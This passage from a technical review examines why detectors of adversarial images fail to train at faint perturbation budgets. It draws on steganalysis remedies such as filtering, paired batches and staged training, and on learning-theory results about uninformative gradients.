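### Later failures at small budgets

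A similar pattern appears in face recognition. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) trained the same network on one-step attack images at several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each trained version at the other budgets. The table gives the percentage of adversarial faces caught, with budgets in brightness steps.

| Training budget | Tested at 5 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 1 |
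|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.7 | 54.3 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 54.1 | 62.0 | 52.5 | 52.9 |

The detector trained at a budget of 2 caught none of the images perturbed at that budget, while the one trained at 3 caught 86.8% of them. Training on the faint perturbation again worked less well than training on a stronger one, as with ε = 400 and ε = 1200. Wang and colleagues say only that an extremely small budget may make training fail.

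This case is less clear than the ImageNet one because these figures leave out false alarms. A detector that catches 53% of adversarial faces may also be flagging 53% of real ones. The version trained at 2 had still learned something, since it caught 99.9% of faces altered by 10 or 15 steps. It behaved more like a detector with a badly placed threshold than one that gives every image the same probability. Wang and colleagues don't regard the failure as a practical problem, because attacks this faint rarely fooled the face recognition system.

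Detectors can fail at small perturbation budgets for reasons other than training. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) uses a hand-built statistic, which fails on one-step adversarial images with ε = 0.0001. The gap between the statistic's clean and adversarial values shrinks with the square of ε, so a perturbation ten times smaller produces a gap a hundred times smaller. At some point the gap is lost among the ordinary differences between images, and changing the optimiser would not recover it.

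A fading signal also tends to make detection decline gradually rather than drop suddenly to chance. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), one detector missed 7% of images from AutoAttack at a budget of 8 steps, 32% at 2 steps and 44% at 1 step. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested EPS-AD, a strong detector, on attacks it had not seen, and its area under the curve averaged 0.94 at budgets of 8 and 16 steps and was notably lower at 4. The ε = 400 result looks different because the score at ε = 800 was at least 85% and a working detector for ε = 400 was already available.

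The training loss is easy to record and would help to settle the matter, as work on a neighbouring problem shows. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) reports attempts to train networks to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones while an attacker alters the training images. When the alterations came from PGD, the loss hovered around 0.69, which is the loss of a network that has learned nothing. With another training method, TRADES, the loss sometimes fell slightly, but accuracy on the validation images still did not improve. The attacker was working against the network throughout, so the cause was probably not a faint signal.

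### Remedies that researchers have tried

One way round the problem is to avoid training a deep detector. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses hand-built features from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. The larger of its two feature sets predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and keeps the prediction errors, which removes most of the picture and leaves the fine noise. It then counts how often each pattern of four adjacent errors occurs, giving 34,671 numbers per image. Simple linear classifiers use these numbers to vote on whether the image is adversarial. Their weights are calculated directly instead of by gradient descent, so training can't get stuck on a plateau.

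Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs with VGG16 as the classifier, as in the failed experiment, but with 25,000 training images. Against the iterative ℓ∞ attack at a budget of 2 steps, the detector was right on about 97% of both clean and adversarial images. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it was right on 88% of clean images and 91% of adversarial ones. Weighting the counts towards pixels that an attack would probably change raised the Carlini-Wagner figures to 92% and 93%. In each case, they trained and tested the detector on the same attack.

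Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, could not reproduce results this good. With the same features and a false positive rate of 5%, they caught between 65% and 80% of adversarial images, depending on the attack. They suggest that subtler attacks or rounding may explain the lower detection rates. An attack computes fractional colour values, but a stored image holds only whole numbers, and Bonnet and colleagues rounded theirs in a way that kept the perturbation small.

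They had much more success with SRNet, a deep network built for steganalysis, and how they trained it is relevant to the ε = 400 failure. They trained it on 15,651 pairs of clean images and one-step attack images, with an average ℓ2 distance of 286, and tested it on fainter attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 93.3% of images from an ℓ2 version of PGD with an average distance of 84, and 94.5% of Carlini-Wagner images with an average distance of 97. All the images were 224 × 224, so these distances are comparable with Metzen and colleagues' budgets if their images were the same size. A distance of 84 is about a fifth of 400, and is equivalent to changing about one colour value in twenty by a single brightness step.

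A deep network can therefore learn to detect perturbations much fainter than those Metzen and colleagues' detector failed to detect, with only about 50% more images. This makes it less likely that their data set was too small, but the comparison is loose. Bonnet and colleagues attacked a different classifier and enlarged their training set with mirrored and rotated copies. SRNet also takes the image itself as input and is designed to avoid pooling, which tends to remove fine detail, whereas the failed detector received only what remained after four pooling layers. Bonnet and colleagues note that even networks of this kind need large collections of images and staged training, from easier examples to harder ones, before they learn anything.

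Staged training would be natural to try at ε = 400, starting with the detector trained at ε = 1200 and training it further on smaller and smaller perturbations. The closest evidence comes from classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) describes adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images, at budgets so large that the loss never fell. On CIFAR-10, training worked at 16 and 32 steps when it started from the weights of a network adversarially trained at 8. Starting from an ordinary classifier's weights did not help, so the earlier stage has to teach something relevant to the later one.

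In that experiment, larger perturbations are instead harder to learn to detect, because the attacker works against the network as it learns and a larger budget makes the attacker stronger. *GAT* (2019) found the same with detectors trained against attacks on themselves: training succeeded within a few thousand iterations at a budget of 2 steps but had not converged after 20,000 at a budget of 8. Large perturbations are easier for a detector that faces only static attacks, so its training would have to start with them.

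## Evidence from the search for hidden messages in images

Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary-looking file, and steganalysis is the attempt to detect hidden messages. The original picture is called the cover image, and the copy that carries the message is called the stego image. A steganalysis network has nearly the same task as an adversarial example detector, since both have to distinguish a picture from a copy with tiny changes. Steganalysis researchers have seen training stall often enough to have standard remedies for it.

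The payload is the amount of hidden message per pixel, in bits per pixel (bpp). For JPEG files, researchers instead count bits per nonzero frequency coefficient, the numbers that a JPEG stores in place of pixels. Yousfi (2022), in *Deep Learning for Image Steganography and Steganalysis*, sets out how payload relates to the number of changes. If a scheme raises each pixel by one brightness step with probability β and lowers it by one with probability β, the most it can hide per pixel is

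H(β) = −2β · log₂ β − (1 − 2β) · log₂(1 − 2β)

A payload of 0.4 bpp therefore requires changing at least about one in 16 pixels, and a payload of 0.1 bpp at least about one in 90. At these minimums, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.25 of a brightness step for the larger payload and 0.11 for the smaller, well below the full step at which Metzen and colleagues' detector failed.

Modern schemes don't spread the changes evenly. They give each pixel a cost ρ, which is high in smooth areas such as sky, and set

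β = e^(−λρ) / (1 + 2e^(−λρ))

where λ is chosen to reach the desired payload. Most changes then fall on edges and textures, where natural variation masks them. The schemes WOW, HILL and S-UNIWARD differ mainly in how they calculate the costs, and J-UNIWARD does the same job for JPEG files.

Steganalysts usually measure a detector by its detection error, which is the average of its false positive rate and the share of stego images it misses, at the threshold that minimizes this average. Random guessing gives an error of 50%.

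### Slow and failed training at low payloads

Wu, Zhong and Liu (2017), in *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for Image Steganalysis with Shared Normalization*, compared their network with two sets of hand-built features, SRM and maxSRM. maxSRM also uses an estimate of where a message is likely to be. The table gives the detection error on S-UNIWARD, in percent.

| Detector | 0.4 bpp | 0.3 bpp | 0.2 bpp | 0.1 bpp | 0.05 bpp |
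|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM features | 20.7 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| maxSRM features | 18.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 | 35.6 | 42.0 |
| Network | 16.5 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 35.2 | 42.1 |

All three get worse together, so the weak signal causes much of the difficulty at low payloads, and that part would remain even with perfect training. But the network's lead over maxSRM also shrinks, from 2.3 points at 0.4 bpp to nothing at 0.05 bpp. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, at low payloads the changes are confined to the most complex regions, which make up a small part of most photographs, so the network has little relevant data and overfits. Second, those regions look like noise, and convolutional networks are better at learning regular patterns.

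For the lower payloads, the network started training from weights learned at higher ones. Without this head start, training may fail entirely. Singh, Sur and Mitra (2021), in *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis*, call it well known that a detector trained at a low payload performs worse and sometimes doesn't converge, though they report no failed runs of their own. Training curves in *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* (2016) show slower progress at 0.1 than at 0.4 bpp. Every image in that experiment used the same secret key, which made the task easier than usual.

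Yousfi reports a case in which a network failed to learn a signal that was certainly present. SRNet, the steganalysis network that Bonnet and colleagues later trained on adversarial images, was given JPEG coefficients directly and had to detect messages hidden with the nsF5 scheme at a payload of 0.2. It did not converge under its usual training schedule, although a simple classifier using hand-built features had an error of only 4.17%. Two cut-down versions of SRNet did train on the same data, with errors of 13.36% and 25.46%.

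The full network eventually reached 5.35% after Yousfi doubled the batch size, trained for longer and started from weights learned at a payload of 0.4. Training took 5 days instead of 1.2. Because Yousfi made all three changes at once, it's unclear which of them mattered.

Changing the form of the input worked better than any of this. The best evidence of nsF5 is how often each coefficient value occurs, and convolutions are apparently poor at counting values from the raw numbers. Yousfi replaced each coefficient with a row of zeros and a single 1 marking its size, which turns counting into averaging. A small network with this input reached 3.49% after about 13 hours of training.

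### Starting with high payloads

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning And Transferring Representations For Image Steganalysis Using Convolutional Neural Network*, proposed training a network first on stego images with a high payload and then on ones with a lower payload. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *CIS-Net*, explain that this should help because the picture's own fine detail can swamp the message at low payloads. A network that has already learned from high payloads where messages tend to be has less to search through. Their network starts at 0.5 bpp, and its weights at each payload become the starting point for the next lower one. Singh and colleagues start at 0.4 bpp and then continue at lower payloads for 200 passes over the data, with a very small learning rate of 10⁻⁷.

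Neither group reports what happens at low payloads without the earlier stages, so the gain over direct training is unknown. Wu and colleagues did, however, test networks at payloads other than the ones they were trained on. At 0.1 bpp, their 0.4 bpp network had an error of 41.4%, compared with 35.2% for the network that was trained further at 0.1 bpp. At 0.05 bpp, the two errors were 47.5% and 42.1%. The later stages therefore improve detection well beyond what carries over from training on strong signals. This makes staged training look more promising for Metzen and colleagues' ε = 400 images.

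### Filtering out the picture

When a network is trained on raw pixels, the image content, rather than the hidden signal, dominates the optimisation (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018, *Deep Steganalysis*). The traditional remedy is to use a fixed high-pass filter as the network's first layer.

One common filter gives the central pixel a weight of −4, its four direct neighbours 2 each and its four diagonal neighbours −1 each. The weights add up to zero, so the output is 0 for a flat patch of any brightness and for a patch that brightens steadily from one side to the other. If a hidden message raises the central pixel of such a patch from 100 to 101, the output changes from 0 to −4. Textured areas produce large outputs even without a message, which is why content-adaptive schemes hide messages there.

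Singh and colleagues measured how filters affect detection of WOW at 0.5 bpp. With no filter, their network's error was 11.2%. A single fixed filter reduced it to 10.8%, a bank of 30 fixed filters to 8.2%, and 30 learned filters to 5.6%. The learned filters started as copies of the fixed ones. When they started from random weights instead, the error was 8.1%, hardly better than with the fixed bank. The payload was high and the network trained successfully without any filter, so this experiment shows that filters improve a working detector, but not that they help one that fails to train.

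Labels alone may be too little to learn such filters from. Wang and colleagues add a second training signal: part of the network has to reconstruct the cover image, and the rest sees only the difference between the input and the reconstruction. The loss is

J = (1 − λ) · J_class + λ · J_reconstruction

with λ = 0.999, so that nearly all the weight is on reconstruction. Compared with a fixed filter, the error fell by between 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points on three schemes and did not improve on S-UNIWARD. People who train adversarial example detectors could use the same method, because they also have the clean original of every altered image.

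Whether a network needs fixed filters depends on how much training data it has. Chaumont (2020) writes in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* that fixed filters speed up convergence and are probably necessary with only 4,000 pairs of images. SRNet learns its own filters, but it needs more than 15,000 pairs and careful initialisation. Metzen and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet pairs, which is between these two figures.

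A network can also lose the signal after the first layer. Yousfi, Butora and colleagues (2020), in *ImageNet Pre-trained CNNs for JPEG Steganalysis*, varied the start of one network and scored it by a weighted area under the curve, which gives double weight to the region where the true positive rate is below 40%. The score was 0.935 at full resolution. Halving the resolution by skipping every second position reduced the score only to 0.921, but halving it by averaging neighbouring values reduced the score to 0.845. Averaging removes the fine detail that carries the message, which a high-pass filter would keep.

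The basic design has changed little since. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) still describes detectors that begin with high-pass filters or residual layers, and uses SRNet to judge new hiding schemes. Some recent tests measure how few examples a detector needs. *Style as Cover* (2026), which hides one picture inside another, trains separate detectors on 10 to 100 pairs and tests each on 200 more. In *StegGNN* (2026), SRNet needed at least 100 training pairs to exceed 95% accuracy against a new hiding method based on neural networks. That is very few by the standards of low-payload steganalysis, so the method must leave a fairly strong trace, although *StegGNN* presents the number as an obstacle for the person searching for messages.

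### Pretraining on other tasks

Pretraining gives a network useful starting weights. Yousfi and colleagues took several networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs and trained them further on ALASKA II, a competition set of 75,000 colour JPEG covers and their stego versions. These networks reached a weighted area under the curve of between 0.932 and 0.939, compared with 0.923 for the best SRNet, which started from random weights. The team conjectures that learning to recognise many kinds of texture helps because hidden messages follow texture.

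Butora, Yousfi and Fridrich (2021), in *How to Pretrain for Steganalysis*, compared three pretraining tasks for SRNet: recognizing objects, detecting J-UNIWARD messages in about 858,000 ImageNet pictures, and predicting an image's JPEG compression settings, which anyone could read from the file. They then trained the network on smaller sets of greyscale photographs. The table gives its detection error in percent at a payload of 0.4. MiPOD is another hiding scheme for raw pixels, and a higher JPEG quality means lighter compression.

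| Starting weights | J-UNIWARD, quality 75 | J-UNIWARD, quality 95 | MiPOD | HILL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.54 | 18.95 | 15.54 | 15.08 |
| Detecting messages | 5.73 | 17.04 | 13.96 | 12.95 |
| Object recognition | 8.17 | 21.50 | 18.39 | 16.76 |
| Compression settings | 9.06 | 21.03 | 17.52 | 16.51 |

Only pretraining on the related task lowered the error, by roughly two points. Pretraining on the other two tasks helped training to start but led to worse detectors than starting from random weights. The comparison isn't quite even, because the network with random weights trained for 400 passes and the pretrained ones for only 100. On ALASKA II, which has a much larger training set, object recognition and message detection were about equally good starting points.

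A different network, EfficientNet-B0, had an error of 50.00% on J-UNIWARD at quality 95 after pretraining on object recognition alone. Butora and colleagues could not get it to train even with each cover and its stego copy in the same batch. After additional pretraining on message detection, its error on the same task was 25.18%. The network's design could therefore represent a useful detector all along, but ordinary training had failed to find one. This is better evidence for an optimisation failure than anything published on adversarial detectors.

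About ten passes of training on the related task gave nearly the full benefit on the tasks where the researchers measured it, although ten passes over both cover and stego images total roughly 17 million pictures.

### Pairing, and a trap in batch normalisation

Many steganalysis networks train with the pair constraint, which puts each cover image and its stego copy in the same batch. When training averages the gradients, the effect of the image's content largely cancels, leaving the effect of the message. SRNet could not begin its message-detection pretraining from random weights until Butora and colleagues used pairs for the first ten passes.

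Pairing can also make a network look better than it is. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalisation, a standard layer that subtracts the batch's average from each feature and divides by the batch's standard deviation. They consider a batch with just two images, a cover x and its stego copy y = x + s, where s is the change made by the message. A convolution W turns them into Wx and Wx + Ws. If E denotes the average over all positions, the batch average is E[Wx] + ½E[Ws]. After normalisation, the two images have averages of

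cover: −E[Ws] / 2σ

stego: +E[Ws] / 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation. The content has disappeared. One image lies below zero on average and the other above it, and the next operation (ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero) makes them easy to tell apart.

Now suppose that the stego image comes from a different picture, x′. The averages become

cover: (E[W(x − x′)] − E[Ws]) / 2σ′

stego: (E[W(x′ − x)] + E[Ws]) / 2σ′

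The published equations contain an extra factor of ½ in front of E[Ws], which does not affect the argument. The difference between two pictures is usually much larger than the message, so this difference now determines which image lies above zero.

Suppose a cover's features average 10 and a message adds 0.2. A batch containing the cover and its stego copy averages 10.1, so subtracting the average puts the cover at −0.1 and the copy at +0.1, before division by the standard deviation. If the stego image instead comes from a picture that averages 13, the cover is at −1.6 and the stego image at +1.6. If the two pictures swap roles, the cover is at +1.4 and the stego image at −1.4. A rule that anything above zero contains a message works perfectly on pairs, but its result on unpaired images depends on which pictures share a batch.

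The argument is weakest for the first layer. Embedding a message raises and lowers pixel values about equally often, so E[Ws] should be close to zero after a single linear filter. It can be larger in deeper layers, where ReLU has already treated increases and decreases differently.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea by training two networks that differed only in their normalisation layers, on S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpp with 20 pairs in each batch. With batch normalisation, the training error fell quickly, but the test error fluctuated with no clear relation to it. Their alternative, shared normalisation, uses one running estimate of the average and standard deviation for all batches, in both training and testing. With this method, the test error fell along with the training error.

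A network that relies in this way on the other images in its batch is useless in practice, because a person checking a suspicious image doesn't have the original. An adversarial example detector could have the same problem if its builders normalised each test batch by that batch's own statistics and put clean images in the same batch as their altered copies. Testing images one at a time, with fixed statistics, avoids this.

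Later work found less need for pairs. Yousfi and colleagues trained SRNet with pairs, reaching a weighted area under the curve of 0.893, then trained it further without them and reached 0.923. They attribute the gain to batch normalisation working properly again, though some of it may have come from the extra training. Their ImageNet-pretrained networks never used pairs and did even better.

Pretraining did not always remove the need for pairs. In Butora and colleagues' experiments on J-UNIWARD at a payload of 0.2, SRNet needed pairs to start learning when it had been pretrained on object recognition, but not when it had been pretrained on message detection. That second network, though, had needed pairs at the start of its own pretraining. Pairs therefore seem most useful for getting a network off the plateau, after which it is usually better to drop them. One exception matters when attacks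 are rare. Butora and colleagues note that pairing can greatly change the error at a fixed low false positive rate even when the weighted area under the curve stays the same.

### How far the comparison extends to adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as "a sort of accidental steganography", and Liu and colleagues based the detector described in the previous section on this idea. Their results, and those of Bonnet and colleagues with SRNet, show that methods built to find hidden messages also find adversarial perturbations from attacks not designed to evade the detector. In both problems the signal is small compared with the picture, and whoever trains the detector has the exact original of every altered image. Remedies that depend only on these two facts, such as filtering and pairing, should therefore work for adversarial examples too.

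Steganographers and adversarial attackers have different aims, though. A steganographer can put changes wherever they are hardest to notice, as long as someone with the key can read the message. An adversarial perturbation has to change a classifier's output, which restricts its possible directions and may leave more of a pattern. SRNet's results fit this. Trained from random weights, it had an error of 15% on HILL at 0.4 bpp, where the average change is at least 0.25 of a brightness step per pixel. Bonnet and colleagues' version had an error of about 6% on adversarial images with an average change of about 0.22 per colour value, even though it had trained on much stronger perturbations. Their images were in colour and contained more than twice as many values, which also makes detection easier, so the attackers' aims may explain only part of the gap.

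A steganographer can also send less data, as *StegGNN* recommends to senders who want to avoid detection. With enough images, a sender can make the payload in each as small as necessary. An attacker can shrink a perturbation only as long as it still fools the classifier. Successful attacks may therefore have no equivalent of the lowest payloads, at which steganalysis networks do little better than chance.

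Liu and colleagues also claim that an attacker can't directly run the usual gradient attacks against their detector, because it isn't a neural network. Research on steganography gives reason to doubt how much this protects it. In *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples* (2018), the sender adds adversarial changes computed on a neural network, and these also help to hide messages from detectors that use hand-built features, as Liu and colleagues' detector does. Detectors trained on such images caught them easily at first, so the method also controls how strongly each image fools the network.

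A defender against adversarial examples is also likely to know less than steganalysis researchers, who usually train and test their detectors on the same hiding scheme, payload and collection of photographs. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of changing the scheme or the collection at a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel. Their network had an error of 13.9% on HILL when trained on HILL, but 33.0% when trained on WOW. When they trained it to detect WOW in the standard grey photographs and tested it on ImageNet pictures, the error rose from 7.6% to 47.3%, close to chance.

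## Why gradient descent struggles with faint signals

Gradient descent can fail to find a good detector even when the network can represent one. This happened when Butora and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0 without first showing it easier messages. Learning theory suggests three obstacles. There may be too few examples to reveal the signal. The gradient may barely depend on the signal, in which case even unlimited examples give training little direction. Or the loss surface may have bad local optima that trap the weights, or saddle points so flat that leaving them takes a very long time.

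Any of these can leave a detector at 50% accuracy on test images, but they need different remedies. The first training step of a very simple detector illustrates the difference well, because the gradient at that step has an exact formula.

### The first step of a simple detector

This calculation is an illustration and doesn't describe any published detector. A logistic detector computes fixed features φ(x) of an image, takes their weighted sum w·φ(x), and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·φ(x))) that the image is adversarial. With labels y = 0 for clean images and y = 1 for adversarial ones, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to w on one image is (p − y)·φ(x).

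Training starts at w = 0, where p is ½ for every image. A clean image x then contributes ½φ(x) to the gradient, and its adversarial version x + s contributes −½φ(x + s), where s is the perturbation. With equal numbers of each,

average gradient = −¼ · E[φ(x + s) − φ(x)]

where E is the average over all images. The direction of the first step therefore depends only on how far the perturbations shift the average of each feature.

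Suppose the features are the pixel values, so φ(x) = x. The shift is then E[s], which is zero if the perturbations average to zero across images. The logistic loss is convex for fixed features, so any point with zero gradient has the lowest possible loss. A linear detector therefore cannot get its loss below 0.693 in this case, even with longer training or a new starting point.

The opposite case is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image. E[s] is then that pattern, so a linear detector can find it. The attacks that Metzen and colleagues used compute a new perturbation from the gradient at each image, so the perturbations may largely cancel when averaged.

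Squared features can detect a perturbation that averages to zero. If z is one pixel value after a high-pass filter and s is now the change in that value, then

(z + s)² − z² = 2zs + s²

When s averages to zero and is uncorrelated with z, the term 2zs also averages to zero. The remaining term, E[s²], shrinks with the square of the perturbation budget ε, so halving ε cuts the signal to a quarter.

Real adversarial perturbations are correlated with the image, because the attack calculates them from it. The term 2zs may therefore have a nonzero average, which shrinks only in proportion to ε. A hiding scheme that raises or lowers each pixel with equal probability is closer to the uncorrelated case, which may be another reason low-payload messages are so hard to find.

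### How many examples the signal needs

Suppose that the perturbations shift a feature's average by 0.01 of its standard deviation. A squared feature shifts by about this much when the perturbation is 12% of the filtered pixel's standard deviation, if the pixel values follow a bell curve. Each batch has 32 clean images and 32 adversarial images made from other photographs. The two sets differ by chance as well, and in units of the feature's standard deviation that difference has a standard deviation of

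√(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.25

The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, so one batch moves the weight in the right direction about 51.6% of the time. Averaging N independent batches multiplies the ratio by √N, so it takes 625 batches, or 40,000 images, to reach a ratio of 1. Even then, the average moves the weight in the wrong direction about 16% of the time.

Many weak features can together make a useful detector. With 10,000 independent features that each shift by 0.01 standard deviations, the best weighted sum separates the two classes by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 standard deviation and is right on 69% of images. A detector that added up gradients computed at the starting weights would be right on about 52.5% of images after ten batches and 64% after 625. Someone who stopped training early would probably conclude that it had failed.

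The features in this example are fixed, but a deep network has to learn its own, which may take far more data. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely and Bardone, 2023) studied how well networks distinguish random noise from inputs with a hidden direction that they can find only from correlations of order four or higher. Neural networks succeeded with a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of input values. With the same amount of data, a method that only trains weights on top of fixed random features did no better than guessing.

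That scaling doesn't carry over directly to images. This experiment has one special direction however many input values there are, but a larger image usually lets an attack change more pixels, which gives a detector more evidence.

### What pairing removes

When each clean image and its adversarial version are in the same batch, the differences between photographs cancel, and the batch gradient is −¼ times the average of φ(x + s) − φ(x) over the pairs. If every image's feature shifted by exactly 0.01, one pair would be enough to measure the shift.

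Some noise remains with squared features, because the term 2zs varies from image to image even when it averages to zero. In the example, this term has a standard deviation of 0.17 in the feature's units, versus 1.41 for the difference between two unrelated photographs. The table compares the two arrangements for perturbations that are uncorrelated with the image.

| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
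| Signal-to-noise ratio of one batch | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Batches needed to reach a ratio of 1 | 625 | 9 |
| Batches needed at half the perturbation size | 10,000 | 35 |

Without pairs, the signal shrinks with ε² while the noise stays the same, so halving the perturbation multiplies the number of batches needed by 16. With pairs, the noise also shrinks, in proportion to ε, so the number only quadruples. This steep growth would help explain why training can work at one perturbation budget and appear to fail completely at half of it, as happened to Metzen and colleagues between ε = 800 and ε = 400.

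The unpaired figures assume new photographs in every batch. In a fixed data set that contains both versions of each photograph, much of the noise from one batch cancels later in the same pass, when the other version appears with the opposite sign, but only if the weights barely change in between. If the perturbations are correlated with the image, the signal shrinks in proportion to ε, as the paired noise does, so the paired ratio no longer depends on how faint the attack is.

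### When the gradient hardly depends on the answer

More images, larger batches and pairing reduce the noise around the average gradient, but they don't help if the average gradient contains almost no information about what the network should learn. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that this happens for some simple problems.

They consider a collection H of possible target functions, one of which, h, supplies the labels. F_h(w) is the average loss of a network with weights w when h is the target. The variance

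Var(H, F, w) = E‖∇F_h(w) − E∇F_h′(w)‖²

measures how much the gradient changes from one target to another, where both averages run over targets picked at random from H. If it is close to zero, the gradient is nearly the same whichever target is correct, and following it can't reveal the right one. Their theorem is

Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|

Here |H| is the number of possible targets, and G(w)² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the gradient of the network's output. The targets must be uncorrelated, so that knowing the value of one doesn't help predict another. The theorem covers the squared loss and a family of classification losses.

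The proof is short for the squared loss. If p(x) is the network's output and g(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, then

∇F_h(w) = E[p(x)·g(x)] − E[h(x)·g(x)]

Only the second average depends on the target h. It measures how strongly h correlates with each component of g. Since the targets are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular directions, so the squared correlations of one component with all of them add up to at most that component's average square. The mean squared correlation over the |H| targets is therefore at most 1/|H| of that average square.

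Parity is the standard example of such a problem. The input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether an unknown subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. There are 2^d possible subsets, and their parities are all uncorrelated. At d = 30 there are about 1.07 billion possible targets, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most G/32,768.

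Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d units, which is wide enough to represent every parity. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing in a reasonable time. The theorem holds for any architecture, including deeper or wider networks. The difficulty comes from not knowing which subset of the bits determines the parity. A suitable network can learn the parity of all the bits when that target is fixed in advance.

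They conclude that uninformative gradients, not local minima or saddle points, caused the failure. The argument is strong because the theorem applies at every setting of the weights. Even a steep loss surface gives no useful direction if it slopes the same way whatever the target is.

Lack of data is not the cause either. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) points out that an ordinary algorithm for solving linear equations recovers the subset from slightly more than d examples. Abbe and Sandon also trained a network on 1,000 pictures of a 13 × 13 grid, labelled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network learned the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. The 1,000 examples were several times what the equation-solving method needs for 169 bits, even though the result looks like overfitting. So a detector whose training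 loss falls while its test accuracy stays at chance may still have had enough images.

The limit on learning parity also depends on how training uses gradients. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent with large batches and a little noise cannot learn parities efficiently from any starting weights. Training on one example at a time can, but only from weights specially constructed to make the network simulate another algorithm, and image detectors are not trained that way.

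### Why detection is probably easier than parity

No one has proved that detecting adversarial perturbations is as hard as learning parity, and it is probably easier. The theorem gives a strong limit only when there are very many possible targets that are almost uncorrelated. In detection, the unknown target is the pattern that separates one attack's images from clean ones. These targets are correlated, because a detector for one attack often works on another, and detectors trained on strong perturbations often score above chance on fainter ones.

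Finding only some of the relevant bits in a parity problem also doesn't improve accuracy. A learner that has found 14 of the 15 is right exactly half the time, the same as one that has found none. A detector, by contrast, does better than chance once it has found one useful filter, and can improve from there.

Abbe and Sandon doubt that ordinary image labels resemble parity. They argue that the objects in a picture correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue, and that a random network is likely to compute something related to that pixel's color. Labels that mark images as clean or adversarial have fewer such correlations, because both versions of a picture show the same objects. A detector has to use fine detail, which content-based features may miss.

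The proof applies to detectors in one respect. When half the images are in each class, E[h(x)·g(x)] is half the difference between the average of g on adversarial images and its average on clean ones. This difference controls the logistic detector's first step. It can be very small when the perturbation is faint, even though detection is a very different problem from learning parity. A small but usable signal is much easier to remedy than an exponentially small one.

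### Intermediate targets

One way to strengthen the gradient is to give the network hints about an intermediate step of the task. *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) tested this on 64 × 64 black-and-white images, each containing three small Tetris-like shapes made of five squares. The network must decide whether all three shapes are the same, ignoring rotation and size.

Most standard methods did no better than chance. Gülçehre and Bengio then built a two-part network. The lower part processes each of 64 patches separately, and the upper part combines the results. In one version, they gave the network a hint by training the lower part to identify the shape in each patch. They trained the other version without this hint. The table gives the error on new pictures, in percent.

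| Network | 20,000 training pictures | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |

One pass with hints was enough for the network to go on and learn the task. Its test error was still 39% after that pass, but when training continued without hints, it reached zero error on both training and test pictures by the 18th pass. The network trained without any hints also reached zero training error, so its trouble on these fixed data sets was partly due to overfitting.

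Gülçehre and Bengio also trained networks without hints on a stream of new pictures that never repeated, to rule out memorisation. One network was still at chance, with 50.1% error, after 1.58 million pictures, which shows that it had an optimisation problem. Another, which rescaled the outputs of its lower part to a standard average and spread, reached 27.5% error after about 1.05 million. Rescaling greatly reduced the problem, although the two networks also differed in size.

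Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which each input was a set of small pictures of a sloping line, and the label depended on whether the number of upward slopes was odd or even. Training on that label alone worked for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also gave the network the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough. They then estimated the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio at the starting weights. With three or more pictures and only the final label, the ratio was so low that the computer's rounding errors could help hide the signal.

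They write that Gülçehre and Bengio blamed local minima in the earlier experiment, and that their own analysis contradicts this. The disagreement is narrower than that suggests, because Gülçehre and Bengio use "effective local minimum" for any point where training stalls, whether a true local minimum, a saddle point or a badly proportioned valley, and say they can't tell which they had found. Their success from a better starting point is consistent with all three.

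One steganalysis network learns to reconstruct the cover image as an intermediate target. A natural equivalent for a detector is to predict the perturbation. The detector would then learn from the change in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values instead of a single yes-or-no label.

### Progress while the loss is flat

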